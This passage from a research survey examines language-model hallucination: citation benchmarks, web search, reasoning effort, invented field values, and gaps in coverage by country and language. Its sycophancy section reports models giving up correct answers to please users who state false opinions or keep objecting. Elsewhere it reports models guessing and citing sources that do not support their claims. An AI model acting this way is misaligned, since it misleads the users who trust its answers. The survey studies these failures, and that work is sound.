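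### How to separate length from content

A decisive experiment would vary the length of the input and the number of hard distractors independently. Researchers could keep the number of distractors fixed while increasing the amount of ordinary, unrelated prose from a thousand tokens to a million, then keep the length fixed while adding distractors. Every question would need a single right answer, so if two passages conflicted, the prompt would have to include a rule for choosing between them, such as preferring the later date.

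Tests should pair the same inputs with both simple lookups and problems that require several steps, because existing results suggest that length may matter for only one of them. They would also need to include frontier models and count abstentions separately from false answers. If accuracy on the harder problems fell as neutral prose was added, with the number of distractors held constant, length itself would be causing harm. If accuracy fell only when distractors were added, developers could focus on what the input contains instead of how long it is.

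## Does supplying sources stop models from inventing?

If missing knowledge were the only cause of hallucination, giving a model the right sources should stop it. Chatbots get sources in two main ways. With web search, the model writes a query, and a tool returns text from the pages it finds. In retrieval-augmented generation, software picks relevant passages from a collection, such as a company's manuals, and adds them to the prompt. Both methods put source text in the context, so the model no longer depends on its weights alone.

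Supplying sources nearly stops models from inventing simple facts. The FActScore benchmark splits generated biographies into separate claims and checks each one. GPT-5 thinking got 3.7% of the claims wrong in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and 1.0% in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. With search, the same model answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so scores can hardly rise further.

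Many web pages state such facts outright, but lawyers, doctors and researchers usually ask questions that need detailed answers drawn from several sources. Search results can mislead models on hard questions, and on SealQA, described earlier, they halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can search the web still invent things when they have to give detailed answers and cite a source for every factual claim.

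### How HalluHard works

The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have 5 to 30. The medical questions come from guidelines public before 2023, so the models could have learned from all these documents in training.

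Each conversation has three turns. The first is an opening question, and the other two are follow-up questions that another language model writes based on the conversation so far. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

An automatic judge, built around GPT-5-mini, then checks the answers in law, research and medicine:

1. It extracts claims that come with a citation. The researchers sample up to five per answer.
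2. It searches for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It opens the full text of the most promising results, including PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words that are most relevant to the claim.
4. It decides whether the reference exists as described, and whether the source supports everything the claim attributes to it. If either check fails, the claim is a hallucination.

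The hallucination rate is then

$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted claims that the judge could check}} \times 100\%$$

In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists, but it says the answers should not change over time.

A true claim counts as a hallucination if its source does not support it, while abstentions and claims without a citation are not counted. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of what a model wrote was false. For programming questions, the judge scores whole answers instead of individual claims, and marks an answer as hallucinated if it contains at least one package, function or installation command that does not exist. The benchmark's overall average combines three rates per claim with this rate per answer, so it is useful for comparing models but does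 not measure the share of claims or answers that were hallucinated.

To test the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge's decisions matched their consensus 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively. For legal cases, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on support.

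Some disagreements arose because the judge was too strict. It rejected one real article because the citation gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. At other times it was too lenient, as when it accepted a legal decision as support for a general rule about trademarks that the decision did not state. Disagreement on support was 12–14%, so any single rate could be several points too high or too low. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same judge checked them all.

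### What search changed

Fan and colleagues ran the test on models released between August and December 2025. To limit the cost, they used only 100 questions each from law, research and medicine, which gave up to 1,500 claims per model in each field. They used all 200 programming questions. The table shows hallucination rates with and without web search for the two models they tested both ways.

| Field | GPT-5.2 thinking: without / with search | Claude Opus 4.5: without / with search |
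|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% / 35.6% | 44.8% / 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% / 52.6% | 84.0% / 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% / 48.8% | 85.6% / 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% / 15.8% | 25.7% / 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% / 38.2% | 60.0% / 30.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, mostly through very large improvements in research and medicine. The improvement for GPT-5.2 thinking was about half as large. Upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, both without reasoning or search, lowered the average by 13 points, so adding search helped at least as much as upgrading.

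Two hallucination rates rose slightly with search, GPT-5.2 thinking's on legal cases and Opus 4.5's on programming. Neither rise is good evidence that search does harm. The legal difference is 2.1 points, and with about 1,500 claims in each condition, its standard error is at least 1.7. The programming difference is 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6. But if search had helped GPT-5.2 thinking on legal cases as much as it helped Opus, the improvement would have been easy to see.

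The models may have had less room to improve in law, where their rates were already much lower. Many of the legal questions also come from bar exams or resemble them. In one, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and a witness wants to testify that the mechanic had planned to visit his mother in a distant city. The model has to find the rule on such testimony and then apply it to the mechanic's case. Search supplies the text of the rule but does little to help the model apply it.

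### Real references that do not support the claim

Search was much better at eliminating wrong references than at making the models represent their sources accurately. Fan and colleagues found that, on research questions, search cut the share of claims with a wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The rate of claims with unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5.

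These two kinds of failure overlap, because a nonexistent source cannot support a claim. Subtracting the claims with wrong references from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source but are not supported by it. The last column gives these as a share of all claims with a real reference.

| Model | Wrong reference | Real reference, claim unsupported | Claim supported | Share of real references that fail |
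|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% | 24% |

Among claims with a real reference, search lowered GPT-5.2 thinking's rate of content failures from about two-thirds to a half. The second column hardly changes for this model because search also replaced many wrong references with real ones, so more claims could fail on content.

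Still, about half of the working links from GPT-5.2 thinking led to sources that didn't support the claim. The remaining errors are also harder to notice. Wrong references, which a reader can catch by looking them up, made up 37% of the model's hallucinated research claims without search but only 12% with it. To find the others, the reader has to open the source and compare it with the claim.

The search tools probably caused some of these errors. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from search results. A model may therefore have only an abstract or a few lines of text when the user asks for details from the full paper. The judge could read PDFs, so it could catch errors that the models could not check for.

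Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often found research papers. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains why the models' claims failed at such different rates. Encyclopedia articles are easy to open and state general facts plainly, so Opus's advantage may come partly from using sources that are easier to report accurately. Those sources suit a general reader but are less useful to a researcher who needs the original study.

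Fan and colleagues suggest that training data explains why models get content wrong more often than references even without search. A paper's title appears on many web pages, but a detail of its method may appear only in the paper itself. This fits Kalai and Vempala's view that rare facts cause more hallucination than references do. However, 28–39% of the research claims still had a wrong reference without search. Some of these references probably cited real papers but gave a wrong year or page number, since the judge requires every detail to match.

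### More reasoning does not reliably help

A model that writes out its reasoning could detect its own uncertainty about a citation, or check a claim against its source, before answering. HalluHard only partly supports this idea. The table shows hallucination rates on legal cases, without search, at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
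| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% |

Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came from turning reasoning on. As reasoning effort increased further, its hallucination rate rose and then fell, while Opus's barely changed. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 hallucinated less with high effort and no search (25.7%) than with medium effort and search (35.6%), so extra reasoning helped more there than access to sources.

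Fan and colleagues point out that models tend to write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, which creates more opportunities for error. Between low and high effort, the number of different references in Opus's sampled claims rose from 734 to 1,073. But the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, so longer answers raise it only if the additional claims are less reliable than the rest. Even at a constant rate, the user receives more errors in a longer answer. At 45%, an answer with 10 claims has 4.5 hallucinations on average, and one with 20 claims has 9.

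Reasoning had mixed effects in other fields too. It lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%, but GPT-5.2 did no better with it on medical guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2's average was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it, and its programming answers got worse. In Python, the most widely used of the four programming languages tested, all three models hallucinated more with reasoning, by 6 to 11 points. Each Python rate is based on about 150 answers, so a single rise could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain all three.

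Making the choice of tokens less random had almost no effect. Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% when it always chose the most probable token and 59.6% when it sampled as usual. Most of these hallucinations therefore did not come from randomly sampling a less probable token, such as "Sydney" when "Canberra" was more probable.

### When the answer is not in the source

A source can also make a model more likely to answer when it should abstain. For example, a user might supply a web page that names only a fact-checker and ask who wrote the article. The model should reply that the page does not name the author.

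Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* tested this in September 2026 with pairs of pages that differed by one row. One page in each pair contained the requested information and the other did not, but both contained a decoy, such as an old price or the date of the last update. The models received the page's text and had to fill in a set of fields, leaving a field empty if the page did not give the value. Each of the 16 models received up to 36 questions about missing information.

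Without a warning in the prompt, the models filled in 70.7% of the missing fields with made-up values. The share fell to 20.2% when the prompt told them to use an empty value for anything not on the page and added "Do not guess". The table gives the results for some of the models.

| Model | Made-up fields without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
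| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 35 of 36 | 19 of 36 |

The warning gave the models no information about the missing fields, so most of the errors without it were avoidable guesses. The pages were already in the prompt, so a failed search cannot explain the errors. Some of the remaining errors, such as reporting an old price as the current one, may come from misreading the page instead of guessing.

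This test was small, with one run per model, and the company that ran it operates a marketplace for AI services, where buyers have a reason to want such ratings. The test also scored only the pages where the information was missing, so a model that left every field empty would have a perfect score. It therefore does not show whether the warning made models leave out information that was there.

Three commercial services that extract data from web pages also received the warning, but still invented values for 7 of 31, 16 of 36 and 24 of 36 missing fields. Most of the plain models did better than the two worst services, so a specialised tool does not guarantee fewer inventions.

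Long documents can cause the same error. Dilmegani, in *HALC-Bench*, asked models 204 questions about a figure that did not exist in a long document. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, GLM-5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, which may have given it an advantage. Opus 4.8's low score contrasts with Chroma's 2025 tests, in which Claude models abstained most often. A developer's reputation for caution may therefore not hold for every model or task.

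Fan and colleagues found that models tended to hallucinate when asked about something real but obscure, and to abstain when asked about something invented. Some of their 350 short questions were about real but little-known papers and artworks, such as one asking for the dimensions of "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar. Others were about things that don't exist, such as one asking which gallery represented an invented work by an invented artist.

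Fan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to guess about an obscure item than an invented one because the obscure item has left some trace in the training text. This matches Anthropic's finding, described earlier, that a familiar name can suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining to answer. If so, models may be most likely to invent details about obscure subjects, where they most need a source.

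GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek tended to abstain less. All the models abstained much more on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers. On a short question, a model must either give the fact or decline, but in a long answer it can add a doubtful detail to an otherwise correct paragraph.

### Tools, lost context or guessing

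When a model has access to sources and still invents something, it is probably because the search tool didn't return the right text, the text was in the context but didn't influence the answer enough, or the model filled a gap with a guess.

The tools clearly contribute to the errors in HalluHard, since the models could not open PDFs. That explains why a model lacks information, but not why it states a detail anyway and cites a paper for it. A model that can read only an abstract could report what the abstract says and add that it has not seen the full paper. If it invents a result instead, the error has two causes, the tool and the guess, and fixing either would prevent it.

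Guessing has the best evidence of the three explanations. In the test with paired pages, adding a short warning and changing nothing else removed more than two-thirds of the inventions. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found when they let models answer "I don't know". Neither result proves that benchmark scoring taught the models to guess. HalluHard's instructions may also encourage guessing, because a model that must cite a source for every factual claim may add a doubtful citation instead of dropping the claim.

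There is less evidence that lost context causes these particular errors. Earlier experiments found that similar but unhelpful passages lower accuracy, and a web search returns many such passages. But HalluHard did not vary how much text the search returned or record which passages the models received. In Dilmegani's test, the requested figure was not in the document, so the model could not have overlooked it.

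One experiment could separate these causes, using questions that a single known passage answers. Each model would answer every question in three conditions:

- It searches the web by itself, with an error rate of $e_{\text{search}}$.
- The researchers add the right passage to the pages that the search returned, which gives $e_{\text{mixed}}$.
- The model receives only the right passage, which gives $e_{\text{alone}}$.

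The error rate with search then splits into three parts:

$$e_{\text{search}} = \underbrace{(e_{\text{search}} - e_{\text{mixed}})}_{\text{passage not found}} + \underbrace{(e_{\text{mixed}} - e_{\text{alone}})}_{\text{other text interferes}} + \underbrace{e_{\text{alone}}}_{\text{errors that remain}}$$

Suppose the three rates were 50%, 30% and 12%. The search tool would then account for 20 percentage points and the surrounding text for 18. The remaining 12 would be errors that models make even when given only the right passage, such as exaggerating what it says.

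To measure guessing, the researchers would remove the right passage from the mixed set, so that the correct response is to abstain. They would then run the test with and without a stated penalty for wrong answers. The false answers that disappear when the prompt states the penalty would be guesses the model could have avoided. The researchers would also need to state the penalty with the right passage present, to check that the model does not become too cautious to use the passage.

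### Mistakes that carry over into later answers

A model's own earlier answers can also lead to new errors. In HalluHard's legal, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next. The model's previous replies stay in the context with nothing to mark which statements were false, so a made-up reference in the first answer can influence the second as if it came from a reliable source. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise partly to this effect, which Sinha and colleagues called self-conditioning in 2025. The "copies" of invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* may be an example.

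To look for self-conditioning, Fan and colleagues counted how many of the wrong references in the first answer appeared again later in the conversation. On research questions, the share ranged from 3.7% to 20.5%:

| Model | Wrong references in first answers | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 152 | 19 (12.5%) |
| GPT-5 thinking | 223 | 21 (9.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (3.9%) |
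| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 433 | 16 (3.7%) |

This repetition is consistent with self-conditioning but does not prove it. The follow-up questions stay on the same subject, so a model may need the same reference again. If its weights associate a topic with a wrong reference, it could give that reference twice without being influenced by its first answer. Fan and colleagues do not compare these figures with how often correct references reappear, or with how often a model makes the same mistake in a new conversation.

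The follow-up questions may also be harder than the opening ones. In the legal conversations, the model that writes the follow-ups is told to ask something specific about precedents, cases or principles. More specific questions usually require lesser-known facts, so errors could rise even if the answering model ignored its earlier answers.

The programming conversations support this alternative, because their hallucination rates fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one special case, which gives the model fewer chances to invent code. The rates fell even though the context grew longer and could contain earlier mistakes. So the kind of question can outweigh any self-conditioning, and it may account for some of the rise in the other fields.

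Researchers could test this by varying the first answer and comparing errors in the second. In one version the first answer would keep its wrong references, in another it would have correct ones, and in a third the model would get the second question in a new conversation, reworded to make sense by itself. If correcting the first answer reduced errors in the second, self-conditioning would be the cause. A user who spotted a false citation would then do better to start a new conversation, because the mistake remains in the context of the old one. If the error rate was about the same in all three versions, the cause would be that later questions are harder, and a new conversation would not help.

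## Does unintended bias make hallucination worse?

Earlier mistakes in a conversation can bias a model's next answer. So can the opinion a user expresses, the social group of a person in the text, or the amount of training data about a country.

Researchers disagree about whether unintended bias is related to hallucination. Fan and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination if neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents in its context support it. They treat skewed or outdated training data as a separate failure, as they do faulty arithmetic. Lamba and colleagues list biased training data first among the causes of hallucination. They say it can combine with the way a model picks its tokens to produce "compounded hallucination effects", but they do not measure these effects.

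Suppose most of a model's training text gives an old population figure for a city, and the model repeats it. On the narrow definition, this is not a hallucination, because the model reproduced its training data accurately. That definition is useful to a developer, who then knows to fix the data. But outsiders rarely know what the training data contains, and the figure misleads the user either way. The broad definition covers this harm, but it can also include answers that are biased without being false, such as suggesting ravioli in reply to an Arabic prompt. If hallucination means any false or unsupported statement, whatever its cause, experiments can test whether a particular bias produces more of them.

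### Uneven coverage of countries and languages

Models have seen far more text about some countries, and in some languages, than others. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' accuracy varies by country and language. Native speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in five languages. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

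| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yorùbá | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

In English, the models answered about half of the British and American questions correctly but only a fifth of the Nigerian ones. No model exceeded 31% accuracy on Nigerian statistics in any language. When the researchers kept the question in a Nigerian language but asked for the answer in English, average accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, so wording the answer in a Nigerian language was not the models' main problem.

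The grader marked refusals as wrong, so these figures are not hallucination rates. A model that abstained whenever it lacked a Nigerian statistic would score badly without inventing anything. The instruction to give only the answer probably discouraged abstaining.

Timing may also explain some of the gap between countries. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single 2024 survey whose final report appeared in 2025, which may have been too late for some of the models' training. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on the 2006 census, where 9.2% of their answers were correct, but only three questions concern that census.

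The gap also depends on the kind of fact. In a larger English test covering all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 95.8% of questions about culture and 97.7% about politics, but only 26.0% about statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the statistics are hard to learn because they are in tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. If so, letting models look up official tables should help more than further training on African languages.

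Other comparisons change both the country and the language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture correctly but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar drop on the BLEnD test, which asked its Ethiopian questions in Amharic. Such a drop could come from the change in country, the change in language, or both.

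Studies in a single language still find a performance gap between regions. *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on factual lists, found that models of every family and size did worst on Africa and Asia, although 78% of its questions concern North America. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that fact-checking accuracy was 29.5% higher for the Global North than for the Global South.

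Evidence on hallucination, as opposed to accuracy, is less consistent. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, compared five open models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. They found higher hallucination rates in the languages with less training text, especially Icelandic, where up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained at least one hallucination. But *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) covered 30 languages and found no apparent link between the size of a language's online presence and the share of a model's output that was hallucinated.

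The two studies' different denominators do not explain the conflict. The 2025 study found that models write longer answers in well-resourced languages, and longer answers have more chances to contain at least one error. Well-resourced languages should therefore look worse on Thoresen and Smart's measure, but they looked better. The conflict more likely comes from the trained detectors that both studies relied on. The 2025 study checked its estimates against human labels in only five languages, all well resourced, so nobody knows whether its detector works equally well in the others.

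### How two gaps combine

*NaijaFacts* is unusual in testing questions about a poorly covered country in poorly covered languages. Switching the British questions from English to Yorùbá reduced accuracy from 49.2% to 27.5%, or 56% of its previous level. Applying the same factor to the Nigerian questions predicts a fall from 20.1% to 11.2%, which is exactly what the models scored. For the other three languages, the same calculation comes within one percentage point of the measured accuracy.

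So the chances of success multiply, as one would expect if a model has to both understand the question and know the fact. Switching from English to Yorùbá added 21.7 points of error on the British questions but only 8.9 on the Nigerian ones, because the models had already failed on 80% of the Nigerian questions in English. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá therefore raises the error rate more than either change alone, but by less than the sum of their separate effects.

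The effect of language also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When the British and American questions were in Nigerian languages, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did about as well as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost around two-thirds of their accuracy. For the strongest models, a question's country affects accuracy much more than its language.

### Agreeing with the user

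Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adjust its answers to a user's stated views. A related weakness is accepting a false premise in the user's question.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to false premises in medicine. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease that does not exist, and gave them to six models. A response counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail. Across models and prompts, this happened in 50% to 82% of cases. Making the choice of tokens less random did not reduce hallucination. The models did slightly worse on the shorter versions of the cases, so extra text did not increase hallucination either.

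A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate, described in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, lowered the average rate at which models adopted the invented information from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test with GPT-5, which adopted the invention more often than GPT-4o without a warning (65% of runs) but much less often with one (7.67%).

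These models may not have been agreeing with anyone. The cases state the invented detail as fact, and under the unified definition described earlier, a model that treats its prompt as the reference world is right to accept it. This is the reverse of the Sherlock Holmes example, in which a true answer contradicted the prompt. But a doctor who mistypes the name of a test would still want the model to object. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study that tested nine models with more than a million prompts. Those models also repeated false medical claims when the claims appeared in realistic hospital notes.

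Adding a user's opinion to a question is a clearer test of sycophancy. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese searches, to be answered "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". They then asked again with an opinion added, such as "I think the answer is Yes. What do you think?" The table shows the percentage of all replies that were wrong or uncertain.

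| Model | Reasoning | Wrong: no opinion / false opinion / true opinion | Uncertain: no opinion / false opinion / true opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Off | 20.6 / 26.8 / 21.2 | 26.2 / 21.5 / 21.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | On | 29.3 / 41.4 / 25.7 | 9.5 / 2.5 / 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | 21.0 / 22.1 / 22.6 | 27.5 / 30.5 / 29.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | On | 19.9 / 26.9 / 18.5 | 23.3 / 18.3 / 17.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Off | 12.5 / 21.6 / 15.5 | 43.2 / 36.3 / 31.8 |
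| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | On | 21.1 / 31.1 / 21.8 | 16.1 / 5.9 / 5.1 |

In five of the six settings, a false opinion produced clearly more wrong answers than a true one. Both kinds of opinion made the models less likely to abstain in those settings. The presence of an opinion seems to make a model more likely to answer, and the content of the opinion then affects which answer it gives.

Liu and colleagues emphasise replies that changed. With reasoning on, Qwen gave wrong answers to 56.1% of the questions it had been uncertain about once the user stated a false opinion, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Among models run without reasoning, DeepSeek changed the largest share of its correct answers to wrong ones, 12.1%. But it gave about as many wrong answers when the user was right as when the user was wrong, so there is no sign that it tended to agree with the user overall in that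 setting.

The effect of a user's opinion also depends on the correct answer. When answering without reasoning, all three models became more accurate on questions whose answer was "No" after the user wrongly suggested "Yes". The added opinion therefore also shifted these models towards "No", which agreement with the user cannot explain.

A model that resists one objection may still give in to repeated ones. In a conversation reproduced in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a model correctly denies that swimming right after eating causes dangerous cramps. It holds its position through three rounds of objections, then gives in on the fifth turn. Older models that interpret medical images gave in more easily. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* cites a test in which confident users got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reverse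 a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Users who claimed to be senior doctors succeeded most often.

### When a stereotype replaces the evidence

In *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether social bias causes hallucination. They wrote short scenes that make clear who did what, then swapped only the characters' attributes. In one scene, two neighbours receive bad news and one has to keep the other from breaking a coffee table, and the model is asked who reacted violently. In the version that contradicts the stereotype, the calm neighbour has post-traumatic stress disorder and the violent one has wavy hair. A model that names the neighbour with the disorder contradicts the text.

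All seven models tested made the most errors when the scene contradicted a stereotype, fewer when the two characters shared an attribute, and the fewest when the scene matched a stereotype. Five models erred more than 12% of the time on scenes that contradicted a stereotype, while GPT-4o-mini stayed below 6% in all three types of scene.

To test whether a difference was due to chance, the researchers compared two versions of each scene. If $b$ is the number of scenes the model gets wrong only in the first version and $c$ the number it gets wrong only in the second, the test statistic is

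$$X = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 count as significant. By this test, 85 of 105 comparisons were significant, including 32 of the 35 that set a scene matching a stereotype against one contradicting it.

The statistic measures how certain an effect is, not how large it is. Suppose a model sees 1,600 scenes, each in a version that matches the stereotype and a version that contradicts it. In 40 scenes it errs only on the contradicting version, and in 15 only on the matching version. Then $X$ is $25^2/55$, or 11.4, well above the threshold, but the error rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points. Several of the published values are about this size.

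Each question also offered two bystanders with no relevant attribute as possible answers. Swapping the attributes significantly changed how often the models confused the two main characters, but not how often they picked a bystander. Social bias therefore seems to cause a specific kind of error rather than errors in general. The models' confidence was also nearly as high for the stereotyped errors as for correct answers, so detectors based on token probabilities would tend to miss these errors.

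In these scenes the text contains the answer, so the stereotype overrides evidence, much as a shortcut association does. In other cases the model has no relevant evidence. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-5 made the stereotyped choice 94% of the time when judging competence from faces, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 96% of the time. A face is not evidence of competence, so these judgements are unsupported whichever face the model picks. A 2023 study cited in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found that GPT-3.5 showed social biases when its prompts lacked context, which also suggests that models fall back on stereotypes when information is missing.

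Not every stereotyped output is a hallucination. HospiMedica's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models* describes a study that compared the race and gender of 36,000 fictional patients, written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with real patterns of disease. No single patient is a false claim, even if the collection misrepresents who gets ill.

Stereotypes and poor coverage do not necessarily reinforce each other either. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), models preferred the stereotyped continuation for 63% of items in English but only 51% in Swahili. A score near 50% could mean that a model is less biased in Swahili, or that its Swahili is too weak for it to detect the stereotype.

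### Changing only who is asking, or who the patient is

If a model's accuracy depends on who asks the question, some users receive more false answers than others. An earlier study, summarised in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), placed short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate for users who had less education, spoke weaker English or came from outside the United States.

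Later results with other models are less uniform. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) asked two models to predict harmful drug reactions for 25 social backgrounds. The specialised Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was less accurate for postgraduates and people with private insurance, and more accurate for people with little education or unstable housing. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) gave models personas of different races and genders and found little effect on their test scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, scored between 88% and 91% on marketing questions whatever the persona's gender or race. This result does not contradict the earlier one, because playing a role is different from answering someone in that role.

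Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in another paper called *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open models on writing tasks and found that they responded substantially worse to the least fluent English prompts than to the most fluent. The study measured response quality, so it does not show that less fluent users receive more false statements.

A patient's social description affects the medical advice that models give, even when the symptoms stay the same. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a 2025 study in which nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases with 32 social descriptions. The models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for others. In the GPT-5 study by Omar and colleagues, GPT-5 recommended such an assessment in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o did so in 41–73% of cases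 for similar groups.

A recommendation is not true or false in the way that a date is, but a model hallucinates in the broad sense if it justifies one with a need that nothing in the case indicates. These studies counted recommendations and did not check the reasons given for them, so they measure bias but don't show whether it contributes to hallucination.

### An invented example of compounding

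Bias may matter most when something else has already gone wrong. Suppose a model answers questions about the jobs of people in a long report. Sometimes it misses the relevant sentence, and then it either abstains or falls back on whatever job is most typical of such a person. If an error occurs only in this way,

$$P(\text{error}) = P(\text{evidence missed}) \times P(\text{model answers anyway}) \times P(\text{fallback answer is wrong})$$

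In this example with invented numbers, the model misses the evidence 20% of the time and answers anyway in 90% of those cases. Its fallback answer is wrong 10% of the time for people who fit the expectation, which gives an error rate of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 1.8%. For people who don't fit it, the fallback answer is wrong 80% of the time, so the error rate is 14.4%.

Now suppose the report is shorter, so that the model misses the evidence only 5% of the time.

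| Evidence missed | Error rate, person fits the expectation | Error rate, person does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 14.4% |

The longer report adds 1.35 points of error for the first group and 10.8 for the second. Bias multiplies hallucination in the sense that the same weakness with long inputs adds eight times as much error for the second group.

Yet the bias could lower total errors. If 90% of the people in the longer report fit the expectation, the average error rate is about 3.1%. A fallback that ignored the expectation and was wrong half the time for everyone would raise it to 9%. The average hallucination rate can therefore fall while the errors concentrate on people who are unusual for their group.

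The formula leaves out errors the model makes after finding the evidence. Zhang and colleagues' scenes are so short that most of their models' errors were probably of this kind. In the longer report, the model finds the evidence 80% of the time. If the stereotype overrides that evidence in 2% of those cases, it adds 0.8 × 0.02, or 1.6 percentage points, to the error rate. Because these errors don't depend on missing evidence, bias can add to hallucination as well as multiply it in the same model.

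No published experiment appears to have measured this interaction directly, but Liu and colleagues' data on opinions allow a calculation for the last two factors. With reasoning on and no opinion stated, Qwen answered 90.5% of the questions, and 32% of those answers were wrong. A false opinion raised these figures to 97.5% and 42%. The first change alone would have raised the share of all questions answered wrongly by about 2.2 percentage points, and the second alone by about 9.2. The actual rise was 12.1 points, only 0.7 more than the sum. Multiplying the factors instead of adding their separate effects makes little difference when each changes modestly, but it matters when one changes as much as in the invented example.

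### Bias in the judges

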